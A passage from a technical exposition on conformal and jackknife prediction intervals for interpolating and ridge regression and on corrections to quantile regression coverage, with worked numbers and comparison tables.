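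For standardised features, removing example i changes the prediction at a typical new input by about

|R_i| / √(d − n + 1)

With 100 examples, this is 10% of the leave-one-out error at 200 features, 30% at 110 and 58% at 102. So the second condition holds at any fixed γ above 1 as n and d grow, but fails when d stays within a few features of n. Steinberger and Leeb also require the limiting error to be the same for all true weight vectors. The minimum-norm fit does not satisfy this because it loses part of the signal, but their argument should still apply when the signal length is fixed.

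When features only slightly outnumber examples, jackknife intervals tend to be too narrow. They are centred on the full fit, but their width is based on the errors of leave-one-out fits, which are smaller on average. With 100 examples, 102 standard normal features and σ² = 1, fitting the noise adds an average of 100 to the squared error of the full fit, but only 49.5 to that of a fit to 99 examples.

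The jackknife+ avoids this mismatch by also using the leave-one-out predictions. Let ŵ_(i) be the fit without example i. With 99 training examples and a nominal level of 90%, the interval runs from the 10th smallest value of ŵ_(i)·x − |R_i| to the 90th smallest value of ŵ_(i)·x + |R_i|. For the minimum-norm fit, these predictions need no retraining either:

ŵ_(i)·x = ŵ·x − R_i [G⁻¹Xx]_i

The jackknife+ interval widens when the leave-one-out fits disagree at x. Barber and colleagues prove that a nominal 90% jackknife+ interval has average coverage of at least 80% for exchangeable data and any training method that treats the examples symmetrically. In their experiments, the jackknife and jackknife+ usually both came close to the nominal level, but the jackknife could lose coverage when the fit was less stable, while the jackknife+ kept it.

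### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction trains on every example. For each candidate label y of a new input x, it adds (x, y) to the training set, refits the model and computes the n + 1 absolute residuals. It keeps y if the residual at x is no larger than the 90% quantile of all n + 1. When y is the true label, the new example is exchangeable with the others, so the rank argument gives average coverage of at least 90%.

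This procedure keeps every label y if the interpolator can still fit all n + 1 examples, because the residuals are then all zero and zero is never larger than the quantile. In the one-point example, adding the input (1, 0) with label y gives the weights (y, (5 − y)/2), which fit both examples exactly for any y. The prediction set is therefore the whole real line. Its 100% coverage satisfies the guarantee, but the set gives the user no information.

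A positive ridge penalty, however small, breaks the tie between the residuals. As the penalty shrinks, the residuals become proportional to the entries of G⁻¹y for the enlarged data set. The prediction set depends only on their ranks and is usually bounded, even though the fit is almost the same as the interpolator.

Gibbs and Candès study ridge regression with a fixed penalty in the proportional regime. They prove that the coverage of full conformal prediction, conditional on the training set, converges to the nominal level. In the simplest version of their model, ridge regression shrinks all the training residuals by a common factor. Full conformal prediction shrinks the new example's error by the same factor, so it can be compared fairly with the training residuals.

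The result extends to a class of smooth robust losses. It also holds when the user chooses the penalty by cross-validation on the training data alone, as long as the penalty stays away from zero. This saves computation, because the usual theory requires repeating the cross-validation for every candidate label. In simulations with d/n = 0.25, coverage approached 90% about as fast with a cross-validated penalty as with a fixed one. The theorem does not cover the limit as the penalty goes to zero, where only the average guarantee remains.

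### Correcting quantile regression

With fewer parameters than examples, a simple idea is to request a higher quantile than needed. According to the straight-line formula of Bai and colleagues, a requested level t gives coverage of about t − (t − ½)d/n. Setting this equal to τ and solving for t gives

t = (τ − d/2n) / (1 − d/n)

At τ = 0.9 and d/n = 0.1, the user should request a level of about 0.944. Gibbs and colleagues attribute a slightly different formula to Bai and colleagues, with 1 − d/2n in the denominator. That version gives 0.895, which is below the target and would worsen under-coverage, so it is probably a misprint.

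Even the right formula fails when d/n is larger. When the requested level is close to 1, the fitted quantile lies on or above every training label and touches about d + 1 of them. If one of those d + 1 examples is left out, the refitted quantile usually drops below its label. Leaving out any other example barely changes the fit, so its label is still covered. The highest achievable coverage is therefore roughly 1 − d/n, or a little more. At d/n = 0.1 this is just over 90%, whereas the straight-line formula predicts 95% at the highest level.

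This accounts for the limit of about 0.1 in the simulations described earlier. Gibbs and colleagues propose three corrections that work at higher ratios:

- **Level adjustment** changes the requested level and adds a ridge penalty.
- **Additive adjustment** fixes the intercept at a chosen constant, refits the other weights and adds a ridge penalty.
- **Fixed dual thresholding** is a version of full conformal prediction for quantile regression.

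The first two use leave-one-out coverage to choose their settings. Without a ridge penalty, additive adjustment also fails. At ratios of 0.3 or more, it almost always selected the largest intercept allowed, 10, and still under-covered. A larger intercept does not help, because the other weights change to cancel it on the training data. Once the intercept is much larger than the labels, doubling it doubles the whole fit and leaves coverage unchanged.

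A ridge penalty could restore coverage without changing the level, but the penalty usually has to be too strong. In the simulations, tuning both the penalty and the level gave more accurate weights at every ratio.

Gibbs and colleagues found a way to get all n leave-one-out results from one fit. Quantile regression assigns each example a multiplier, which measures how strongly that example pulls the fitted quantile up or down. At τ = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.9 for a label above the quantile, −0.1 for a label below it, and between the two for a label exactly on it. Apart from ties, a negative multiplier means that the quantile fitted without that example would still cover its label, so the share of negative multipliers is the leave-one-out coverage.

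Fixed dual thresholding adds each candidate label to the regression and compares its multiplier with the 90% quantile of the training multipliers. An earlier method by the same group used a random cutoff instead, which gives exactly 90% coverage on average but makes the result depend heavily on chance. With 200 examples and 40 features, the average predicted quantile varied by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the cutoff. Both methods need on the order of d³ operations for each new input, while the other two corrections need only an ordinary prediction.

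The main theorem shows that leave-one-out coverage and the fixed cutoff are accurate in the proportional regime for normal inputs. It requires d/n below 2/π (about 0.64), so it does not apply to the overparameterised case.

The group then tested the corrections on the crime and news data described earlier, using 20 random splits of each dataset. They also tested conformalised quantile regression, which fits the quantiles on 75% of the training data and uses the other 25% to choose a constant that widens or narrows the interval at both ends. All the corrected methods reached 90% coverage. Level and additive adjustment gave the shortest intervals, while the randomised method's median interval was up to twice as long as level adjustment's.

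They also measured how strongly coverage failures were associated with individual features. If a feature marks group membership, no association means coverage within the group is correct. The two thresholding methods did best on this measure. Level and additive adjustment did worse because of their ridge penalties, but still better than conformalised or uncorrected quantile regression.

Overparameterised quantile regression needs a sufficiently large penalty, because a small one can leave the fit unchanged and coverage near 50%. Suppose a model without an intercept minimises the total pinball loss plus a‖w‖². At the minimum-norm interpolator ŵ, the multipliers would be the entries of 2aG⁻¹y. If they all lie between −(1 − τ) and τ, the penalised solution is still exactly ŵ. In the one-point example at τ = 0.9, this holds for every a up to 0.45. With squared loss, any positive penalty changes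 the fit.

Conformalised quantile regression still gives valid coverage for interpolators, but loses its main advantage, which is that its intervals are wider where the fitted quantiles are further apart. When the lower and upper quantile models both converge to ŵ, the method reduces to split conformal prediction with the same width at every input.

### Computation, width and average coverage

The methods differ in how much data they leave for training, how much computing they need, and how much they guarantee.

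| Method | Data for training | Computing | Guarantee at a nominal 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Part | One fit | At least 90% on average, for any model |
| Jackknife | All | One matrix inverse for ŵ, otherwise up to n refits | Approaches 90% if the fit is stable |
| Jackknife+ | All | As above, plus n predictions per new input | At least 80% on average, usually near 90% |
| Full conformal | All | Many refits per new input, unless a shortcut exists | At least 90% on average, but the whole line for interpolators |
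| Early stopping with leave-one-out errors | All | n³ + n²k + nk² operations | Approaches 90% for the actual training set |
| Level or additive adjustment with ridge | All | A few fits | Approaches 90%, proved for d/n below 0.64 |

The width depends more on the accuracy of the underlying fit than on the choice among valid methods. The next table again uses 400 examples, 800 standardised features and r² = σ² = 1, with normal noise. It relies on the limiting error formulas and ignores the randomness of the estimated quantile.

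| Centre of the interval | Distance on each side for 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Minimum-norm fit, all 400 examples | 2.60 |
| Minimum-norm fit, 99 examples held out | 2.45 |
| Best ridge fit, all 400 examples | 2.19 |
| Best ridge fit, 99 examples held out | 2.22 |
| Zero at every input | 2.33 |
| True mean | 1.64 |

Correcting the coverage of the minimum-norm fit gives valid intervals, but here they are wider than intervals that ignore the inputs. With the ridge fit, holding out a quarter of the data widens the intervals by only about 1%.

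Intervals can have correct average coverage but cover some inputs much less often than others. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 at half of the inputs and 3 at the other half, and the model predicts the mean perfectly. Intervals that extend 3.85 on each side of the prediction cover 90% of outcomes overall, but nearly 100% in the first half and only 80% in the second. Fitting variances on held-out data can make the interval width follow the noise, and a conformal step on further held-out examples can then restore average coverage.

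The guarantees also fail if new data come from a different population, because the new example is then not exchangeable with the old ones. If the new inputs in the 400-example problem were twice as long, the excess error of the minimum-norm fit would rise from 1.5 to 6. An interval of ± 2.60 would then cover only 67% of new labels, and we could not detect this from the errors measured on the old data. Bai and colleagues note that coverage for groups or under such shifts is possible only with extra assumptions.
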